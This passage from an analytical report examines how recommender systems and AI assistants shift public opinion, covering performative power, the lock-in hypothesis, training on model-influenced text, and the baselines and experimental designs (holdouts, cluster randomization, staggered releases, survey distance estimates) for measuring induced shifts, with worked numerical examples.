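One response is to train for performative risk directly, so that the system takes its own influence into account. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, recommend this because a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. When the issue is opinion, however, their counterexample is a reason for caution. Read it as a feed with slant θ that moves its users' opinions to 0.75θ. The feed earns engagement equal to slant times opinion and pays a cost of ½θ² for being slanted. At each retraining, the best slant for users as they now are is 0.75 times the last one, so the slant fades to zero and users end up neutral. A company that anticipates its influence faces a total cost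 of

½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²

and does best with the most extreme slant it can choose. The stable point is the worst outcome for the company and probably the better one for the public.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting people as they are "learning" and changing them to suit the model "steering". In the two-group example, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error on people as they are by 0.0064, but the resulting change in people lowers the error by 0.0096. A penalty on induced shifts in effect penalizes steering, and it matters most for a company that has learned to anticipate its own effects.

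### Performative power

How much a company could gain from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define that ability as

P = max over actions f of (1/n)·Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where z(u) is some measurement of person u now, z_f(u) is the same measurement if the company takes action f, and the sum runs over all n people. P describes what the company could do, whether or not it does it.

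If the measurement is a person's opinion, P is the largest average individual change the company could cause. The Wasserstein distance never exceeds the average individual change, so no available action can shift public opinion by more than P.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with low P can do little better than learn from current data, so it has little reason to steer people. They then calculate P in a model in which people change their behavior to get a favorable decision, as video makers might to rank higher. A monopolist can demand effort up to the amount by which its service beats people's best alternative. If the service is worth 10 to them and the alternative 7, it can demand effort worth up to 3. The monopolist's P is highest when it can personalize its decisions. With two competing companies whose services are perfect substitutes, each company's P falls to zero, because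 users go to whichever demands less.

This result probably has little bearing on slow changes of opinion. Competition protects people in the model because they notice when a service makes them worse off and leave. Users wouldn't notice any harm from a one-point tilt in an assistant's answers, so a rival gains no customers by avoiding it.

Hardt and colleagues also consider many companies that share the public equally. If a monopolist could move average opinion by 5 points, each of ten companies could move it by only 0.5. If all ten colluded, they could together move it by the full 5. Assistants with similar slants could have the same effect without an agreement, so a regulator that measured each company's power separately could conclude that none mattered.

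Measuring P exactly would require trying every possible action, but the effect of any one action gives a minimum value for P. Hardt and colleagues propose using existing studies of what happens when a platform swaps the top two items on a page. By the same logic, the estimate from the X experiment implies that X had a power of at least 0.12 standard deviations over the policy views of people who had been on the chronological feed. The page-position method assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect other viewers, which is more plausible for search advertisements than for politics.

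### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that the feedback loop between language models and their users will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to dislodge. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one assistant estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a noisy observation and combines it with the assistant's estimate, and the assistant combines everyone's estimates into a new one. The people and the assistant treat the estimates they receive as independent evidence, so when a person's own view comes back through the assistant, the person counts it again.

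Let a be the weight the assistant gives to each person's stated confidence, and b the weight each person gives to the assistant's. Beliefs fail to reach the truth when

(N − 1)·a·b > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Confidence then quadruples each time beliefs pass from the people to the assistant and back, while new observations add only a fixed amount, so errors from the first rounds outweigh everything people learn afterward. When the left side is 1 or less, beliefs converge on the truth.

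For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. However, Qiu and colleagues note that people and systems tend to trust each individual less as the group grows. If the assistant gives each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes b > 1, so lock-in requires people to trust the assistant more than their own evidence. The theorem also counts any final belief other than the exact truth as false, however close it is.

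The researchers next simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano. Each held a view on one of four topics taken from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for younger generations. In every round, an "authority" played by the same model broadcast a summary of everyone's views, and the simulated people updated their own. On all four topics, their views converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, the average rose from close to 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds.

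Averaging can't explain the shift to 0.9, because a group that keeps moving toward its own average stays at that average. The shift must have come from how the language model summarized or revised views. The researchers had also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived during the run.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with a ChatGPT mirror site over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept the 2.5 percent most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. If the loop narrows people's ideas, variety should begin to fall faster when the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data.

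On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could test. Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for who they were, all six measures of variety pointed downward after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant.

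Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version of a chatbot may be better at some tasks and attract different questions. The study also measured which subjects people raised with a chatbot, and someone can raise fewer moral subjects without changing any belief. The researchers suggest that AI companies run randomized trials on their own users.

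When a recommender learns from users it has influenced, their opinions don't always converge. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated this loop and found that some starting distributions of opinion polarize more easily than others, and that content with many of the possible slants did not move opinion at all. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) models content creators who adapt alongside their audience and reports that balancing diversity with personalization kept opinion from splitting into clusters.

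### Text that earlier models have influenced

Language models increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Researchers worry about "model collapse", in which models that learn from their own output lose some of the range of human writing. Hardt's analysis suggests that a modest supply of human text prevents it. If 10 percent of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance between the model and human writing shrinks by 10 percent per round, leaving about a tenth after 22 rounds. The distance shrinks more slowly if developers keep all the old machine-written text. When each round adds equal amounts of human and machine text to a growing pool, the distance after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/√t, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

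The calculation assumes that models haven't influenced the people who write fresh human text. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) challenges that assumption. Developers can filter out synthetic text, keep older archives and pay people to write, but the writers still aren't independent if models have already shaped how they think and behave. According to the paper, nobody has studied the complete loop, in which models make people's output more uniform and are then trained on it.

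A small calculation shows how much filtering could achieve. Suppose half of the training text is machine-written and half human, that human writers take half their slant from the current model, and that the final stage of training adds a 1-point tilt to every new version. Three quarters of the slant in the data then comes from the previous model, and the tilt accumulates to

1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 points

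away from people's own position. Removing all the machine-written text lowers the model's share to one half and the tilt to 2 points. Only text by uninfluenced writers brings it down to the original 1 point, and archives from before chatbots get older every year. In all these cases the loop multiplies a tilt that some other part of training introduced. If there is no tilt and people keep some views of their own, the model returns to their position. Nor has the loop yet visibly narrowed what models tell people, since the variety of information in their answers grew between 2022 and 2025.

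### Penalties that look one step ahead

Most proposed penalties compare opinion before and after one version of a system. In a loop, the effect of one version can be a small part of the total. Suppose the first release moves average opinion by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale, and each retraining then moves it by 0.9 times the previous step. The steps are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and they add up to

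0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 points

A tolerance of 1 point per release would miss every step, as with the repeated 5 percent pull toward the center. If opinion has a standard deviation of 20 points, the total drift turns a tied vote into about 67 to 33. Even with no tolerance, a penalty that the company calculates before launch from the expected effect of the first release would cover only a tenth of the eventual shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) makes the related point that the effects of a feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

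A company could penalize the projected total instead. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of the loop, because each change is a fixed multiple of the one before. Here, the ratio is 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, and the formula above gives the total of 9 points. In practice, it is hard to measure the steps precisely enough. In an experiment with 20,000 people in each group, like the earlier one, each step has a standard error of about 0.1 points. The estimated ratio could easily be 0.75, which implies a total of 3.6 points, or above 1, which implies drift without limit. With 2 million people in each group, which a large platform could manage, the range narrows to roughly 8 to 11 points. Hardt also shows that the method fails if people's views are changing for other reasons between versions.

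Even a penalty on the full shift can fail if the company keeps updating its estimate of what people would otherwise think. Carroll and colleagues' per-user penalty relies on a learned model of how preferences develop. If a company retrained such a model on the two groups after they had settled at 66 and 34 percent, the model would predict those same figures without the recommender. The measured shift and the penalty would both be zero, even though the gap would still be 8 points wider than before the recommender arrived.

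## What to compare with when nearly everyone uses AI

The penalty in the two-group example fell to zero because the company had changed what it compared people with. Every penalty on opinion change needs a baseline. Nobody can observe what people would have thought without the system, so designers use substitutes, each with its own errors.

### Five baselines for one system

Suppose average support for a policy stood at 50 on a 100-point scale when a company launched a feed with a built-in assistant. The feed's users now average 58. Without the system, the news alone would have brought them to 54, so the true induced shift is 4 points. The table uses invented numbers to show typical errors the company might make when measuring this shift.

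| Baseline | Average support | Measured shift | What it wrongly flags | What it wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions at launch | 50 | 8 | Changes caused by news, events or a new generation | A system that keeps its users from learning what everyone else learns |
| People who don't use the system now | 55 | 3 | Existing differences between users and non-users | Influence that reached non-users through users |
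| Users moved to a chronological feed | 56 | 2 | Ranking that corrects the chronological feed's own slant | Influence that lasts, for example through the accounts people follow |
| The previous version | 57 | 1 | Repairs to the old version's slant | Everything the old version had already changed |
| A neutral reference assistant | 56 | 2 | Answers more informative than the reference's | Any slant the two assistants share |

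All five also flag a system that changes minds by giving people accurate information.

Random and chronological feeds can both change people's preferences, so neither is a neutral baseline, even though no algorithm picks the posts. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the random feed shifted most users' preferences, so a recommender that left people as they were would have differed from that baseline. A chronological feed favors accounts that post often. On X, news organizations supplied more than a quarter of the chronological feed and about a ninth of the algorithmic one. The algorithm may suppress news, or newspapers may post all day, so that a chronological feed shows more of their posts than people want. Gauthier and colleagues report that posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one.

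The previous version is the easiest baseline because companies routinely compare new versions with old ones. Hardt and colleagues' measure of performative power has a related weakness, because the result depends on which actions researchers list as available to the company. If the list contains only versions with the same slant, the measured power over opinion is zero, however far those versions have all moved the public. Adding "switch the system off" to the list would solve this in principle.

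A reference assistant works well in persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so the comparison captured the persuaders' full effect. A company measuring ordinary use faces a harder choice, because its reference assistant must respond in some way when a user asks about immigration. If the reference declines, any informative answer counts as inducing a shift. If it answers, its own slant becomes part of the baseline, and assistants from different companies tend to slant in similar directions. A search engine might once have served as the reference, but search results now often begin with an AI summary.

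### Who is left to compare with

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly users. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that the company's figure of 1.2 billion may count some people more than once, because one person can have several accounts and devices.

National surveys are more useful for finding non-users. In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots and 24 percent used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Overall use was 33 percent in 2024, although the question's wording has changed since. AI summaries above search results matter more for baselines, since 60 percent of adults read them in 2026, 30 percent didn't, and 10 percent weren't sure. So at most 40 percent of adults use neither chatbots nor AI summaries, and the real share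 is probably lower.

Fewer people use chatbots for politics. Only 13 percent of American adults get news from them, and Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 percent asked them about that year's elections. Many people therefore still don't use chatbots for direct political advice, but they are a poor guide to what users would think without chatbots.

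Comparing chatbot users with non-users can mislead partly because the two groups differ in age. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 77 percent of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot, compared with 34 percent of those under 30. Suppose that no chatbot has ever changed anyone's mind, and that support for some policy is 65 percent among people under 30, 55 percent among those aged 30 to 49, 45 percent among those aged 50 to 64 and 35 percent among older people. With Pew's usage rates and roughly the current age mix of American adults, 54 percent of users and 47 percent of non-users would support the policy. Someone comparing the two groups could wrongly conclude that chatbots had shifted opinion by 7 points.

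Researchers can adjust for age, but it is harder to adjust for people's reasons for not using AI. Among non-users, 60 percent gave lack of interest as a major reason and 45 percent gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy. People who distrust chatbots may also distrust newspapers or scientists, and no standard survey measures all the attitudes that might affect both their politics and their use of AI.

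Non-users also hear about AI's answers from their friends. In the earlier conversation model, with a stubbornness of 0.3 and an assistant that moves its users' original opinions 5 points, the gap between users and non-users settles at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, however many people use the assistant. The shift in public opinion does depend on that number:

| Share of the public using the assistant | True shift in average opinion | Gap between users and non-users |
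|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 1.5 |

At 20 percent use, the comparison overstates the shift in public opinion. At 95 percent it misses more than two thirds of it.

*New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 95 percent of the 1,054 full-time British undergraduates surveyed already use AI. Even if the other 5 percent were typical students, a sample of 1,000 would include only 50 nonusers, and comparing them with the 950 users would give a standard error of about 0.15 standard deviations. That is three times the drift that would turn a tied vote into a four-point win.

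Younger teenagers may have no earlier opinion to compare with. Faverio and Sidoti (2025) report in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* that 64 percent of U.S. teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten use them daily. A 14-year-old who asks an assistant why rents are rising may be forming a first view on the subject. Researchers could compare today's teenagers with those of ten years ago, but the result would mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that has changed.

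### Switching off a system that has already moved people

When there are few non-users, the obvious way to create some is to take the system away from a random group of users. The X experiment shows the risk, since turning the algorithm on moved people's policy views but turning it off had no detectable effect. If the algorithm's influence outlasts it, a switch-off test measures only the part that wears off:

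measured effect = induced shift × share that wears off during the test

Suppose a feed has moved its users 4 points over several years and a tenth of that wears off in seven weeks. The test would show 0.4 points, and a company could publish that figure in good faith as evidence that its feed has little influence. But the result would be near zero whether the feed never changed anyone or its effects last, and the second case is more worrying.

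Removing more of the system's lasting effects can help. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving a platform altogether also cuts people off from the accounts the algorithm led them to follow, and that deactivating Facebook reduced polarization in a 2018 experiment. But people keep whatever they came to believe while using the platform.

When a company removes a feature for a test, the recommender too may still reflect months of behavior that the feature caused. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized field experiment on a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote a social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and this change persisted after the campaign ended because the recommender had learned from how people behaved during it. The paper recommends judging interventions by their long-term effects on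 the whole system.

### Holdout groups from before the launch

A company can avoid the switch-off problem by randomly choosing a holdout group before anyone has used the new system. That group keeps the older version, or goes without the feature, for months or years. An earlier calculation showed that surveying 20,000 people in each group before and after can reveal a drift of 0.05 standard deviations. If only 5 percent of people answer surveys, the company needs to hold out 400,000 people, which is 0.4 percent of a platform with 100 million users.

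People don't leave a service at random, though. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows how a new algorithm can do well in a short test but cause harm in the long run, if it greatly improves the service for one group of users and slightly worsens it for another. Such departures can also be mistaken for a change in opinion. Suppose 1,000 people get a new feed, and on some question half are at 50 and half are at 70, for an average of 60. If the feed annoys 100 of the people at 50 into leaving and changes nobody's mind, the average among the remaining users rises to 61.1. The company can avoid this error by surveying everyone it originally assigned to the feed, including those who left.

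Members of a holdout group can also use a rival's assistant, and then the comparison shows only how one company's product differs from its competitors'. They still talk to the other 99.6 percent of users, so in the conversation model the company would measure only 1.5 points of a nearly 5-point shift.

### Randomizing regions or friend networks

To include influence that passes between people, researchers can assign whole clusters, such as towns, schools or groups of friends, to have the system or do without it. The price is a larger sample, because people in the same cluster resemble one another and each additional person brings less new information. Compared with assigning individuals, the sample must grow by a factor of

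1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between clusters. With clusters of 500 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is

1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98

so an experiment that would have needed 40,000 people now needs about 439,000, in 878 clusters. A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, but averaging over 500 people removes most of their individual variation and none of what they have in common.

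Surveying more people in each cluster soon stops helping. A cluster never gives more information than 1/ρ independent people would (50 here), even if it has millions of members. If a company randomized the 50 American states, each side of the experiment would be equivalent to at most 25 × 50 = 1,250 independent people. With a single survey after the launch, the standard error of the difference between the sides would be at least 0.04 standard deviations, nearly as large as a drift of 0.05. Randomizing small towns would give far more clusters, but people have more contacts outside their town than outside their state.

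Those outside contacts weaken the comparison. In the conversation model, with half the clusters using the assistant, the difference between the two kinds of cluster is

1.5 / (1 − 0.7·(1 − w))

where 0.7 is the weight people give to what others think and w is the share of what they hear that comes from the public at large. If w is 1, clusters make no difference and the answer is the familiar 1.5 points. If w is 0, the experiment recovers the full 5. If a fifth of what people hear comes from outside, it recovers 3.4.

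The larger effect also offsets some of the extra sample, because the number of people an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is designed to detect. Detecting an effect of 5 points takes about one-eleventh as many people as detecting one of 1.5 points, enough to cancel the whole increase from clustering. At 3.4 points, the clustered experiment needs about twice as many people as one that assigns individuals, but it gives a much better estimate of the shift in public opinion.

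### Staggered releases, outages and bans

Companies seldom launch a product everywhere on the same day. If they chose the order at random, regions still waiting could serve as the comparison group for regions that already had it. Suppose opinion moves from 50 to 53 in the early regions and from 48 to 50 in the waiting ones over the same six months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

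(53 − 50) − (50 − 48) = 1

In reality companies tend to launch first where demand is high or regulation is light, and these places may already have been changing differently.

Once the last region gets the product, there are no regions without it left to compare with. Analysts sometimes then compare late regions with early ones, which can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose the product raises opinion by 1 point in a region's first six months with it and by 2 more in the next six. If early regions get it in January and late regions in July, then from July to December opinion rises 1 point in the late regions and 2 in the early ones. The estimated effect is 1 − 2 = −1, although the product raised opinion everywhere.

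Outages and bans are natural versions of switch-off tests and share their weakness. Outages usually last only hours, too short to reveal much about opinion. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, but determined users could disguise their location. Age limits are more promising because they apply to people who haven't yet formed habits. In December 2025 Australia began barring children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, so researchers can compare people just below and just above the cutoff. That comparison would measure only the effect of a short delay, and it would cover social media rather than AI.

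*Retention Induced Biases* suggests a natural experiment in recommenders that a company has stopped developing. Because those systems stay the same, their users gradually approach whatever state the system produces in the long run.

### Estimating a change in the distribution

With a comparison group in place, researchers still have to measure how far apart two distributions are. For answers on a line, the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute from ordinary survey tables. At each point on the scale, take the share of people at or below it in each survey, find the gap between the two shares, and add up the gaps:

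W₁ = Σ |F_now(x) − F_baseline(x)| × (distance to the next point)

Suppose the answers to a five-point question go from 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent to 10, 15, 40, 25 and 10 percent. The running totals go from 10, 30, 70 and 90 to 10, 25, 65 and 90. Two of these totals differ by 5 points, so the distance is 0.10 of a step.

Two surveys of the same unchanged public will practically never give identical tables, and the formula adds up the differences without letting them cancel. The estimated distance is therefore above zero even when nothing has happened. For opinions that follow a bell curve and two surveys of n people each, the average estimate is about

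1.29 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each survey, which is a normal size for a poll, that comes to 0.058, more than a drift of 0.05. A company penalized for this number would pay for sampling noise. With 20,000 people per survey, the average falls to 0.013.

Subtracting the expected noise of 0.058 doesn't work. If opinion had drifted by 0.05, two surveys of 1,000 people would give an average estimate of about 0.072, and the subtraction would leave only 0.014. A better method is to pool the answers from both surveys, split them at random into two groups, compute the distance between the groups, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the distance between the actual surveys is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled distances, opinion has probably changed. With a drift of 0.05 it usually wouldn't be, and the right conclusion is that the surveys are too small to detect the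 change.

Measures of variety have the opposite bias, because small samples miss rare views. If a public holds 1,000 equally common ideas, a random sample of 1,000 texts will contain about 632 of them and a sample of 2,000 about 865. An analyst who collected half as many texts this year as last year would see a drop in diversity even if opinion had not changed, so samples should be the same size.

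Text has the advantage that archives go back to before chatbots. To estimate opinion from it, researchers train software to label each post "for" or "against" and then correct for its mistakes. If the software is right 87 percent of the time on each side, as Tsirtsis and colleagues' classifiers were overall, the share it labels "for" is

0.13 + 0.74p

where p is the true share, and researchers can solve for p. The correction fails if the error rate changes. Suppose people begin to polish their posts with AI, and the software now mislabels 15 percent of "against" posts instead of 13. With opinion still evenly split, the corrected estimate rises from 50 to 51.4 percent. AI-assisted paragraphs also make their writers seem more extreme than they are, so a comparison of posts from before and after chatbots partly measures the editing.

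### What companies publish and what outsiders can obtain

No platform or AI developer appears to publish regular estimates of how far its systems shift public opinion. The closest examples are the experiments Meta ran with academics during the 2020 election, a one-time collaboration. Some AI developers publish tests of political slant in their models' answers, but these don't measure what users come to believe. Platforms commonly keep holdout groups to measure engagement, so they could add a short opinion survey with little extra work, though they may have reasons not to want the results.

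Outside researchers can recruit their own participants, as the X experiment did, but working independently has drawbacks. YouGov contacted 13,265 people, and 4,965 finished. Gauthier and colleagues could check which feed people used only for those who installed a browser extension, and 89 percent of that group were on the assigned feed. For everyone else, they relied on self-reports. They also note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without researchers knowing.

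Outsiders can sometimes study a platform's effects without recruiting participants. The page-position method that Hardt and colleagues propose doesn't require an experiment on the platform or knowledge of what its algorithm optimizes, but it is better suited to measuring effects on clicks and viewing time than on beliefs.

In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Article 40 doesn't oblige a company to run a new experiment, so researchers can't use it to create a holdout group. It also covers only services that the European Commission has designated, which leaves out a standalone assistant until the Commission designates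 it.
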